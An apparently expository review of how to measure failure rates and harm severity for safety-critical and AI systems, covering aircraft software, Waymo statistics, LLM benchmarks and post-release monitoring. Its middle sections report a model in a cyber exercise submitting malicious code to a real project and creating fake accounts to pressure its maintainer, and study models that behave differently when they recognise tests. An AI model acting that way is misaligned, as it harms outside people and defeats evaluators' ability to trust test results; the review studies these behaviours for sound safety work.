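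The limit is not excessive. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour gives a fleet of 1,000 aircraft about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and the system is one of many on board.

Even testing a thousand copies in parallel would take centuries. Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs but can be tested quickly. If a system has a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing in ten hours, they would expect testing to take 1.1 million years to produce the first failure if the system handles ten inputs a second, but only 1.3 years if it handles one a day and each test takes a tenth of a second. A flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so its tests cannot run much faster than real time.

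Multiplying the failure rates of parts worked for the hospital, but the method depends on the parts failing independently. For example, engineers can have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one run in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, the system fails at a rate of about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the probability of failure in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

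Experiments suggest that different versions of a program do not fail independently. In the best-known experiment, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this to some inputs being harder than others. If one version fails on an input, that input is probably difficult, so another version is more likely to fail on it too.

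A long test can easily miss this. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in ten million hours, about a thousand times as often as independence would suggest. A team could test for 100 years and most likely never see a joint failure. The hospital avoids this problem by measuring how staff perform on lists that already contain an error, which it can do because people know how to write a dangerous list. The same method doesn't work for a flight program, because nobody knows how to write the inputs that make it fail, and engineers who found such an input would fix the program.

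People have drawn opposite conclusions from these calculations. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) recounts that some engineers wanted to give up on probabilities for software, while others used the argument to defend certification by development process, reasoning that regulators cannot demand a proof that nobody can supply. Littlewood and Strigini reject both views. They argue that if the evidence cannot support 10⁻⁹, regulators should know this when they decide whether to accept the system. They also deny having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, although others often attribute to them a limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand. Cheap computing has made much longer simulated tests possible since 1993, and the main doubt about these tests is whether the simulator is realistic and the program that checks the results is correct.

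According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its strictest safety level, but acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### What 271 million miles can settle

Self-driving cars do not need failure rates as low as those of aircraft, and they have already driven many miles on public roads. Human drivers in the United States were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the zero-failure formula, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher.

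That calculation comes from *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the RAND Corporation. It concluded that developers would need hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. The test fleets of the time would have taken tens or hundreds of years to drive that far. It is harder to show that cars are safer than human drivers than to show that they are equally safe, and detecting a 20% improvement would take about 5 billion miles. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reproduces that figure from the study.

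Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has now driven about as far as the first of those calculations requires. Its published mileage through June 2026 totals 271 million miles with no human driver, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Compared with an average human driver over the same distance in those areas, it reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse (55 fewer crashes) and 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag inflated (357 fewer). Both comparisons count crashes regardless of fault. The previous update, published on 24 June (Waymo, 2026), covered 220 million miles and had almost identical percentages.

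The precision of these percentages depends on the number of crashes behind them. Avoiding 55 serious crashes, a 95% reduction, implies that human drivers would have had about 58 and Waymo had about three. If the crashes are independent and the human figure is exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99%. The airbag figures imply about 78 crashes instead of 435, which gives a narrower interval of roughly 78% to 86%. Chance cannot plausibly explain differences this large. More miles will not resolve whether the human benchmark is a fair comparison.

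Deaths are so rare that 271 million miles is slightly too few to show that self-driving cars match human drivers, even if no one dies. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance. Showing parity would take 275 million miles without a death, or 435 million with one. Waymo's comparison also combines deaths with serious injuries, so a 95% reduction in the total could hide a much smaller reduction in deaths. Some engineers want self-driving cars to be 100 times safer than people, which would take about 27 billion miles without a death to show.

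The record also covers only particular roads and software. According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Zhao and colleagues point out that developers usually update their cars while the miles accumulate, so a total may combine several versions of the software. Waymo collected these miles largely by putting the cars into service. Kalra and Paddock had asked whether test driving could prove a car safe before release, and it still cannot do so for deaths.

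### Counting what engineers knew beforehand

Before a driverless car goes on the road, its developers simulate it, check its emergency systems and test it on closed tracks. The zero-failure formula leaves out this evidence, just as it left out how many of the laboratory's 1,000 models were good.

Bayesian statistics can include it. An assessor starts with a prior, meaning a probability for each possible failure rate, and updates it as results come in. But few assessors can defend a complete prior, and when a test has no failures, the details of the prior can determine the answer. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as "I am 90% confident that the car meets its design goal". The method then searches all the priors that fit this statement for the one that gives the least favourable result.

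Zhao and colleagues apply it to a car designed to be 100 times safer than a human driver. To support the weaker claim that the car is at least as safe as a human, the least favourable prior puts 90% on a car that only just meets the design goal and 10% on one only just worse than a human. The odds in favour of the good car start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. Clean miles therefore have to multiply the odds by 19/9, or about 2.1:

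> e^((human rate − goal) × miles) = 19/9, which gives about 69 million miles

This is a quarter of the classical 275 million. An assessor who was only 10% confident beforehand would start at odds of 1 to 9 and need 476 million miles to multiply them by 171, which is more than the classical method requires. By the same formula, if the hospital had good reason to be 90% confident that its model makes dangerous errors in at most 1 in 10,000 lists, it would need 830 clean lists instead of 2,995 to support the limit of 1 in 1,000.

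The result therefore depends a lot on the assessor's starting belief. At 95% prior confidence, the car would need no miles of driving. No amount of driving can support a claim stronger than the design goal, because the assessor has stated no belief about rates below it. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025, one of the method's developers acknowledged that strong claims "remain hard to prove" and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence before it.

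For AI systems, the weak point in this argument is the starting confidence. If engineers put no trust in the model itself, as Bloomfield and Rushby advise in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), most of the 90% confidence has to come from the conventional safeguards around it.

The conservative method also requires far more testing once failures occur. Zhao and colleagues compare how many miles each method needs to support a death rate 20% below the human rate, assuming 43 deaths. The classical method needs 5 billion miles and the conservative method needs 79 billion. A car that meets the goal might be so safe that it would almost never have a fatal crash, so under the least favourable prior, the deaths are strong evidence that this car does not meet it.

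A change of city or software weakens the evidence too. Suppose a car has driven 69 million clean miles in one city and its makers want to make the same claim in another. If they are certain that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, they need no further miles. If they are 99% sure, they need 19 million clean miles there, and if they are 80% sure, 170 million. The last figure exceeds the original 69 million because the first calculation used 90% confidence that the car met its design goal in the first city, while the second uses only the weaker belief that the new city is no more dangerous.

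Intuition about what is conservative can also fail. Salako and Muhammad study what an assessor may conclude after one failure of a monitor that decides whether to override a self-driving car. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. If the log records only "a failure", a finite number of further clean decisions can restore 95% confidence. If it records a false alarm, the same prior beliefs can leave confidence at zero however many clean decisions follow. This happens because the assessor has not ruled out that a monitor good enough to meet the target never raises false alarms, and if that is true, this monitor cannot meet the target. Leaving out the type of failure therefore made the system look better. An assessor can avoid this problem by justifying a minimum rate, however small, for each type of failure, but this takes evidence about both types.

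### Forecasting failures that a small test never produced

Both methods so far record each case as a success or a failure. With a language model, a tester can learn more from a single case because the model chooses its words partly at random. A prompt that usually gets a refusal might get a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability and use it to predict failures that did not occur in a small test.

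They observe that the riskiest prompts account for much of the risk. The worst of 100,000 prompts will usually be worse than the worst of 1,000, and they found that the increase follows a regular pattern. If *Q*(*n*) is the elicitation probability that one prompt in *n* exceeds, then −ln *Q*(*n*) shrinks by roughly the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold.

Suppose, to take invented numbers, that it halves each time:

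| Number of prompts | −ln *Q* | Chance that the worst prompt works on one try |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1 in 55 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 1 in 7 |

A team that tried each of 1,000 prompts once would probably see only refusals. From the trend, it could still infer that 100,000 prompts are likely to include one that works about once in seven tries. Jones and colleagues fit a straight line to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test, on a scale where the pattern is linear, and extend the line. Extreme value theory gives reasons to expect this shape in the tail of many distributions, but does not guarantee it for a particular model.

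Most of the team worked at Anthropic, and they tested the method on the company's Claude models. They generated up to 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, made forecasts from small samples and checked the forecasts against the rest. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of only the most dangerous ones. Underestimates are the more serious error here, since a developer who relied on them could release an unsafe model.

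A factor of ten is a wide margin for a safety requirement. The method also gives a best guess without a confidence level, so a team could not use it alone to show that a model meets a limit. It is more useful as a warning. If a test of 1,000 prompts found no failures but the trend rose steeply, the team would have good reason to run a larger test before release.

Measuring elicitation probabilities can take a lot of computation, so for most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one specific sentence, such as an instruction for making chlorine gas. This takes a single pass through the model but misses every other wording of the same instruction. In a smaller experiment, they sampled at least 100 answers to each prompt and checked them for a telling keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would work more than half the time.

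The forecasts also assume that the prompts in testing and in use come from the same source. An attacker who learns from each refusal and rewrites the prompt breaks that assumption, and Jones and colleagues did not test for this. They also did not extrapolate by more than a factor of 1,000, because checking a longer forecast would have meant generating millions or billions of prompts. A developer who has 1,000 test prompts and expects a billion requests would have to extrapolate by a factor of a million.

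## From a failure rate in testing to a frequency in use

A forecast from a small test is useful only if the test has the same mix of prompts that users will send. Safety benchmarks, the standard test sets developers use to compare models, rarely have that mix. Their makers usually pick prompts likely to cause failures, because nobody learns much from a test that every model passes. The failure rate on a benchmark can therefore be much higher or lower than the rate in use.

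### Weighting failures by how often they arise

Suppose a benchmark consists of requests for help with stalking someone, and a chatbot helps with 10% of them. If 1 in 10,000 of its users' messages is a request of this kind, then:

> failures per message = failure rate on such requests × share of messages that are such requests
>
> 10% × 1 in 10,000 = 1 in 100,000

Researchers call the share of messages the prevalence. It corresponds to the number of exposures in the hospital's equation. To cover several kinds of request, the developers add up the products.

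The correction works only if the benchmark's requests are typical of real ones. Suppose the benchmark contains unusually cunning requests, which make up only 5% of real attempts. The chatbot helps with 10% of those and 0.2% of the rest. Its failure rate across all real attempts is then 5% × 10% + 95% × 0.2%, or 0.69%, so it fails on about 1 in 1.4 million messages. The first estimate was about 14 times too high. It would have been too low if the benchmark contained only blunt requests and real stalkers spread theirs over a long, innocent-looking conversation.

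### What 210 benchmarks measure

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that most measure neither likelihood nor severity in a way that could support a decision.

For 166 of the benchmarks (79%), the main or only result is a pass-or-fail rate. Some benchmark papers call this rate the "probability" of unsafe behaviour, although it depends on the choice of prompts, and they typically give no confidence interval. Yu and colleagues prefer the term "observed frequency". Only 36 benchmarks distinguish more serious harms from less serious ones, and only 14 of those justify their levels, for example by citing earlier research or industry standards. The other 22 rely on their creators' judgement or on labels from a language model, or give no reason.

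The tests also differ from ordinary use. Yu and colleagues found that 89% of the benchmarks use a fixed set of data and 68% test single exchanges, while real conversations often last longer. They classed 170 benchmarks as testing for known dangers with known triggers, and only two as testing for unforeseen behaviour. They coded the benchmarks by hand and describe the counts as indicative.

To get closer to a likelihood, they propose the prevalence correction, which uses the share of requests that a model does not refuse as its failure rate. They apply it to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. The refusal rates come from the AIR 2024 benchmark, and the prevalences come from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The last column below repeats their multiplication.

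| Kind of request | Not refused | Prevalence | Result as printed | Result recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Hate or toxicity | 4.9% | 0.14% | 7 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Violence or extremism | 19.4% | 0.79% | 1.15 × 10⁻² | 1.5 × 10⁻³ |
| Sexual content | 15.2% | 5.93% | 1.2 × 10⁻³ | 9.0 × 10⁻³ |

The printed results for violence and sexual content don't follow from the printed inputs. Swapping the two prevalences reproduces both results, so somebody probably swapped them, but the arithmetic can't show whether this happened in the printed table or in the calculation. The most frequent failure is sexual content, at about 1 in 110 messages, if the printed prevalences are right, but violence, at about 1 in 87, if the printed results are right. A team that used the table to decide what to fix first might pick the wrong problem.

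The general argument holds despite the error, because the shares of requests that the model doesn't refuse differ by a factor of at most nine, while the corrected frequencies differ by a factor of at least 800.

More seriously, the two inputs may not describe the same kind of message. The benchmark contains requests that a model should refuse. If WildChat's violent category includes a novelist's fight scene or a question about a historical massacre, multiplying the two inputs counts some good answers as failures.

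Yu and colleagues also estimate the financial cost of one type of failure. In a copyright test, GPT-4 Turbo failed on 0.6% of prompts. They imagine a platform with 3.6 million queries a year, of which 1% are jailbreak attempts, meaning prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. At the tested failure rate, those 36,000 attempts would produce 216 failures. If 0.2% of failures lead to a legal claim, the platform can expect 0.43 claims a year, which would cost about $13,600 at an average of $31,591 per claim. Yu and colleagues round every factor to a power or half-power of ten and get $10,000. The estimate is probably too high, because they count every jailbreak attempt as an attempt to get copyrighted material.

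### More than a million people a week

For a real service, the developer has to supply most of these numbers. OpenAI published some of them in October 2025 in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, which estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, according to Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025), so the estimate comes to more than 1.2 million people a week.

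OpenAI also tested its updated GPT-5 model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. An automated grader scored 91% of the responses as compliant with the company's guidelines, up from 77% for the previous version.

OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to produce bad responses, and it warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". Multiplying 1.2 million by the remaining 9% therefore doesn't show that 108,000 people a week get a bad response. The units also differ, since the 9% applies to test conversations and the 0.15% to people, who may have several conversations in a week.

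Yu and colleagues suggest treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in use and adding a safety margin. But the failure rate on a test built from hard cases, like OpenAI's, is more likely to overestimate that risk.

OpenAI does give a result for real traffic, but only as a relative change. After the update and other new safeguards, the rate of non-compliant responses in this area fell by an estimated 65%. That could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5%, or from 0.1% to 0.035%. If each of the 1.2 million people received one relevant response a week, 42,000 responses a week would still be non-compliant in the first case and 420 in the second.

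| Factor | Published | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.15% of users per week, 0.05% of messages | Conversations per person, different people per year |
| Failure | 9% on hard test cases, a 65% fall in real traffic | The actual rate in real traffic |
| Harm given failure | Nothing | How often a bad response makes things worse |
| Severity | Nothing | How serious the resulting harm is |

OpenAI could calculate the missing failure rate from its own records. The probability of harm given a failure is much harder to estimate, because someone would have to find out what happened to people after they closed the app and compare those who got a bad response with those who got a good one.

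The choice of unit changes how rare these conversations look. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages, or 1 in 2,000, contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. It also estimates that 1 in 670 users show explicit signs in a given week. Because the second estimate leaves out implicit signs, neither can be converted into the other.

A yearly figure also depends on how many people have such conversations in more than one week. With a steady 800 million users, the yearly total would still be 1.2 million if the same people had them every week, but it would be 62 million, or 7.8% of users, if different people had them each week.

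Even the 0.15% is uncertain. OpenAI detects these conversations automatically and accepts some false alarms to avoid missing too many real cases. If its detector wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 ordinary users, false alarms would make up two-thirds of the 0.15%. Clinicians also disagree about what counts as a bad response. When they rated responses on mental health and emotional reliance, they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

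OpenAI does not seem to have published a newer figure for the share of users. Yu and colleagues made a rough estimate for American teenagers in 2026. They multiplied the estimated 5.4 million who have used AI for mental-health advice by an assumed frequency of use, each company's share of users, and the rate of each problem among teenagers.

In scenarios about suicide attempts that caused injury, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both responded inadequately in 12.5% of cases. Because ChatGPT's share was 59% and Claude's 3%, the estimated number of such conversations a month is about 46,200 for ChatGPT and 2,300 for Claude. After weighting by severity and by how inadequate the responses were, Yu and colleagues put ChatGPT's monthly burden of potential harm at about 14 times Claude's. But per conversation, Claude's burden was nearly 50% higher than ChatGPT's by their figures.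 The burden per conversation would be more useful to a parent choosing a chatbot, and the monthly total to a regulator deciding which company to inspect first.

These numbers are uncertain, partly because the grader was a language model that gave the same verdict as an expert on 77% of 30 sampled items. The row for Google's Gemini also seems to contain a mistake, since its 10% share should give about 7,800 conversations under the paper's formula, not the 14,000 printed. Yu and colleagues present the results as possible exposure, not as a count of people harmed.

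### Why the rate changes after release

Even if OpenAI published its failure rate in real traffic, that rate would describe only one version of the system during one period. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) expresses the gap between results in use and results on a benchmark as a sum, with one term for each assumption. The sum is approximate, because relaxing several assumptions together can have a different effect from relaxing them one by one. It is meant to rank the assumptions so that developers can check the most important ones before release.

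One assumption is that people will use the same configuration as the testers. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model's actions went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). The institute had switched off the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, which helps to show what a model can do. But the resulting rate of 21% is not an estimate of how often a model with those safeguards would do the same.

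A change of configuration can also make a system worse than its tests suggested. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on one task for a long time. During limited use inside the company, staff saw kinds of failure that the existing tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access until it had built new tests and monitoring. The computing budget also matters. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that agents solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing, so a test with a low cap can understate what the same agent will do for a customer who pays for more.

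A system's inputs can change even if the system doesn't. If the share of messages with signs of suicidal thoughts rose from 0.05% to 0.1%, the number of bad responses to them would double at the same failure rate. The failure rate itself would rise if a larger share of those messages came from teenagers who hint at their problems, and the model handled hints badly.

A developer can train a model to refuse every prompt in a fixed benchmark and report no failures, but attackers will deliberately write new ones. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated method for attacking the best-defended systems. It finds universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests.

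### When models recognise a test

A model's behaviour can also depend on whether its input looks like a test. Suppose a model fails in 10% of ordinary cases but in only 1% of the cases it identifies as tests. If it identifies 60% of the test cases, the measured failure rate is 60% × 1% + 40% × 10%, or 4.6%, less than half the rate in use.

The July incident shows that a model's belief that it is being tested can have the opposite effect. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concerns the most serious run, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. In its written reasoning, the model treated the maintainer, a real person, as a simulated character in the exercise.

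In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed that run with simulated tools, so nothing could reach the internet. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. It still attacked in every run they observed, so a test that only asked the model questions would have missed the problem. After they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

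They also built 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Each exercise started with a record of failed attempts to solve it by permitted means, and the cyber safeguards were off. Mythos 5 tried to deliver the code in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The rates were 8% for Claude Opus 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1, and zero for Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5. These rates are useful for comparing models, but they need a prevalence correction, like any other benchmark result.

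Even comparisons between these rates are hard to interpret. In 89% of GPT-6 Astra's runs, its reasoning included a statement that the tool results were fabricated. This was true, so the model might have behaved better with real tools, and its rate of 32% may be too high. The newer Claude models' rates may be too low, because their reasoning referred much more often than Mythos 5's to the possibility that the exercise was a test of alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers intend. Mythos 5's reasoning did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot confidently attribute the fall from 60% to nearly zero to better alignment.

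GPT-5.5's result of zero is doubtful for another reason. When the model didn't attack, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles rather than the harm an attack would do, so it might attack if the obstacles were smaller.

Studies that directly manipulate a model's recognition that it is being tested have reached different results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews several of them. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that statements about being in a test had little effect on benchmark behaviour when appearing in the reasoning of open-weight models (models anyone can download and run). Aranguri and Bloom found that such statements made Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, refuse more requests.

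Some of the disagreement may come from differences in the kind of test a model identifies. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined Qwen3-32B, another open-weight model, on a set of safety prompts. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated the prompt as a test of ability rather than safety. An average over both kinds of test could show almost no effect from recognizing a test.

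Discarding every run in which the model mentions a test may not solve the problem, as Montoya, Haskins and Adams show in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They trained two coding models to add type hints, which are notes about what kind of data a program expects, more often in tests than in deployment. They then removed every mention of testing they could detect in the models' reasoning. The difference in behaviour remained, at 7% in one model and 65% in the other.

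Hua et al. (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, instead adjusted a model's internal activity during the test. They had trained the model to have the same habit, and the adjustment made it behave as it would in deployment. They could check this result because they had planted the habit and knew what it was. A tester who applies the method to an ordinary model lacks that knowledge.

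Testers also can't reliably infer how much a model's behaviour will change from how well it recognises tests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied 37 open-weight models and found only weak relationships between how well a model detects tests, how much its behaviour changes and how easily testers can control the change. Only one of the 15 correlations was significant.

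Developers can at least check whether a model can distinguish their tests from real use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often Beam, a language model, mentioned being in a test during safety evaluations and during real use. The rates were similar except in the jailbreak tests, which suggests that most of the evaluations were reasonably realistic. However, the comparison cannot detect recognition that does not appear in the model's output.

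### Replaying real conversations

The most direct way to get representative prompts is to take them from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message, and had an unreleased model write the next response. Another model then graded the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of bad responses is the forecast. It needs no separate correction for prevalence because the sample already contains each kind of message in the proportion found in real use.

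After release, Williams and colleagues measured the same rates in real traffic. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the measured rates. When a rate had changed by at least half since the previous model, replaying conversations predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, was correct in 7 of 13. The models mentioned testing about as often in replayed conversations as in real use, and much less often than in traditional tests.

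Overall, though, the method's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The method beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed, but nobody knows beforehand which rates will change.

Williams and colleagues' worst forecast was for a form of cheating they call calculator hacking. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the replay and the live product, such as tools that worked differently. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The age of the conversations mattered less than they had expected, so for these releases, changes in inputs over time caused less error than differences in configuration.

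Williams and colleagues sampled no conversations from business customers or from people who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data. They also left out Temporary Chats, which a person in distress might well prefer, and conversations with attached files. They replay only one response at a time and cannot sample uses that people will invent after the new model comes out.

Testing can miss rare failures too. The team's threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour was about 3 cases per 100,000 responses, so a misbehaviour just below that rate could happen nearly 30,000 times in a billion responses without being detected. Hard test cases are still necessary for finding such failures, even though they can't show how common the failures are.

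### How long a test result stays valid

A good sample also goes out of date. *Tailorable Risk-Informed AI Test and Evaluation Strategy (TRAITES) Framework* (Lanus, Meno and Freeman, 2025) proposes setting the test schedule according to how the system changes. A system that never changes after release gets one test, at the end of development, while one that its developers update at intervals gets tests at intervals. A system that keeps learning in use needs nearly continuous testing. Since nobody can test every input, the team has to decide what will trigger a test. The team also needs a baseline and a long enough history to recognise gradual drift.

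Lanus and colleagues warn that faults will go undetected if a system is updated more often than it is tested. If a company changes its chatbot's instructions every week and tests once a month, about three in four versions go out untested. This mismatch is easy to check for and probably common. Their proposal to test unchanging systems only once is harder to defend, because the users can still change. They say test schedules should account for a changing environment, but their workshop presentation includes no trial of the framework that would show how often such a system needs retesting.

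Some requirements tools, such as VNVSPEC, keep old test results indefinitely. A team could instead give each result an expiry date, after which it would have to reconsider whether the result still applies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* makes a similar case for whole systems, recommending that they be governed less by evaluation before release and more by staged release, live data and permission that has to be renewed.

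The team has to derive the expiry date from an assumption about drift. Suppose tests support a failure rate per message of half the limit, and the prevalence of the dangerous request grows by 5% a month. The rate will reach the limit after about 14 months, so the result should expire before then. The result should also expire immediately if the developers change the model, its tools or its safeguards. An expiry date doesn't protect against sudden changes, such as a new jailbreak that spreads in the second month and makes the result wrong a year before it expires.

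Continual estimation is meant to catch such changes as they happen. In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) treat risk as a quantity that keeps changing after release. Their proposed monitor predicts how the system and its surroundings will interact, measures how far the actual interaction differs from the prediction, and infers which part of the system could explain the difference. It keeps separate risk estimates for the data, the hardware and the model, and each of these parts has a share of a total risk budget. When the estimates get too high, the monitor changes how the system uses those parts.

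Banerjee and Raju prove that the system stays within its budget under stated assumptions. The guarantee depends heavily on those assumptions because the monitor never directly observes harm or its probability. Someone must first specify how bad each outcome is and how much risk is acceptable. Surprising interactions may be harmless, and harm may be predictable. If a chatbot has always given poor responses to people in crisis, a monitor trained on its normal behaviour will predict more of them. The basic version also has no separate estimate for human oversight or the setting in which people use the system, though Banerjee and Raju allow for adding them.

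A simpler approach is to have people review a random sample of conversations and raise an alarm when failures become too frequent. This measures failures directly, but it is slow when they are rare. Suppose the normal rate is 1 in 10,000 and reviewers read 1,000 conversations a week. They would expect to find about five failures in a year, or about ten if the rate doubled, and a difference that small could easily arise by chance.

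## How severity of harm is measured

The reviewers in that example counted each failure once, whether it annoyed a user or contributed to a death. The risk equation also requires a measure of how severe each failure was. Few AI safety benchmarks grade harms by severity, but safety engineers have done so for decades.

### Categories and quantities

The US military standard MIL-STD-882E sorts harms into four ordered categories. A harm belongs in a category if it meets any one of that category's criteria, which Hobbs and Li reproduce.

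| Category | People | Environment | Money lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Irreversible, significant damage | $10 million or more |
| 2. Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | Reversible, significant damage | $1 million to $10 million |
| 3. Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one day's work | Reversible, moderate damage | $100,000 to $1 million |
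| 4. Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working days | Minimal damage | Less than $100,000 |

Analysts can assign these categories quickly and with little data, but the categories only rank harms. The top category has no upper limit, so a crash that kills one person gets the same rating as a crash that kills 300.

Averaging the category numbers can make the worse of two systems look better. Suppose two AI purchasing systems each have two accidents. System A loses $2 million both times, so its average category is 2. System B loses $50 million once and $10,000 once, so its average is 2.5, which is closer to "negligible". B looks safer, although it lost more than twelve times as much money. If the categories were numbered 1,000, 100, 10 and 1 instead, B's average would be about five times as bad as A's. Both sets of numbers put the categories in the same order, but their averages rank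 the systems differently, so neither average is a valid way to compare them. Counting the accidents in each category is more reliable.

Analysts can measure money, hours of outage, injuries and life-years lost on ratio scales, where zero means none and twice the number means twice the amount. They can therefore add and average these measurements, but they still have to choose the unit. If one system kills two people who each had ten years left to live, and another kills one person who had fifty, the first is worse by deaths and the second by life-years.

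### From crash speed to the probability of injury

For some physical harms, severity is testable because researchers know how a measurable quantity relates to injury. Nobody can test a braking system by driving into people, but a simulator can record the speed of each collision. An injury-risk curve turns that speed into a probability of serious injury. To build one, researchers collect records of real crashes, note the impact speed and the injuries, and fit a curve, often this one:

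> P(serious injury) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(*v* − *m*) ÷ *s*))

Here *v* is the impact speed, *m* is the speed at which half of the people struck suffer a serious injury, and *s* sets how gradually the risk rises. With invented values of 50 km/h for *m* and 10 km/h for *s*, the curve gives:

| Impact speed | Probability of serious injury |
|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 1.8% |
| 20 km/h | 4.7% |
| 30 km/h | 12% |
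| 40 km/h | 27% |
| 50 km/h | 50% |
| 60 km/h | 73% |

An engineer can use the curve to turn a limit on the probability of injury into a limit on impact speed. If the probability of serious injury must stay below 10% in any collision, the car must never hit a pedestrian at more than 28 km/h. SMIRK, the simulated braking system, would have failed that requirement when its car hit a running pedestrian at close to 58 km/h.

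Testers have to convert each speed to a risk before they average. Two collisions at 10 and 50 km/h have an average speed of 30 km/h, which corresponds to a 12% risk on the curve, but the average of their two risks is 26%.

The curve also depends on who gets hit. If older people reach the 50% point at 40 km/h, a collision at 28 km/h gives them a 23% risk, not 10%. Crash records tend to leave out people who walked away, which makes low speeds look more dangerous than they are.

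### Harms without a curve

Psychological harm has no physical measure of severity comparable to impact speed in a crash. Questionnaires can measure symptoms of depression, but a tester would still have to establish whether a chatbot caused a change in the score. People may have turned to the chatbot because they already felt worse.

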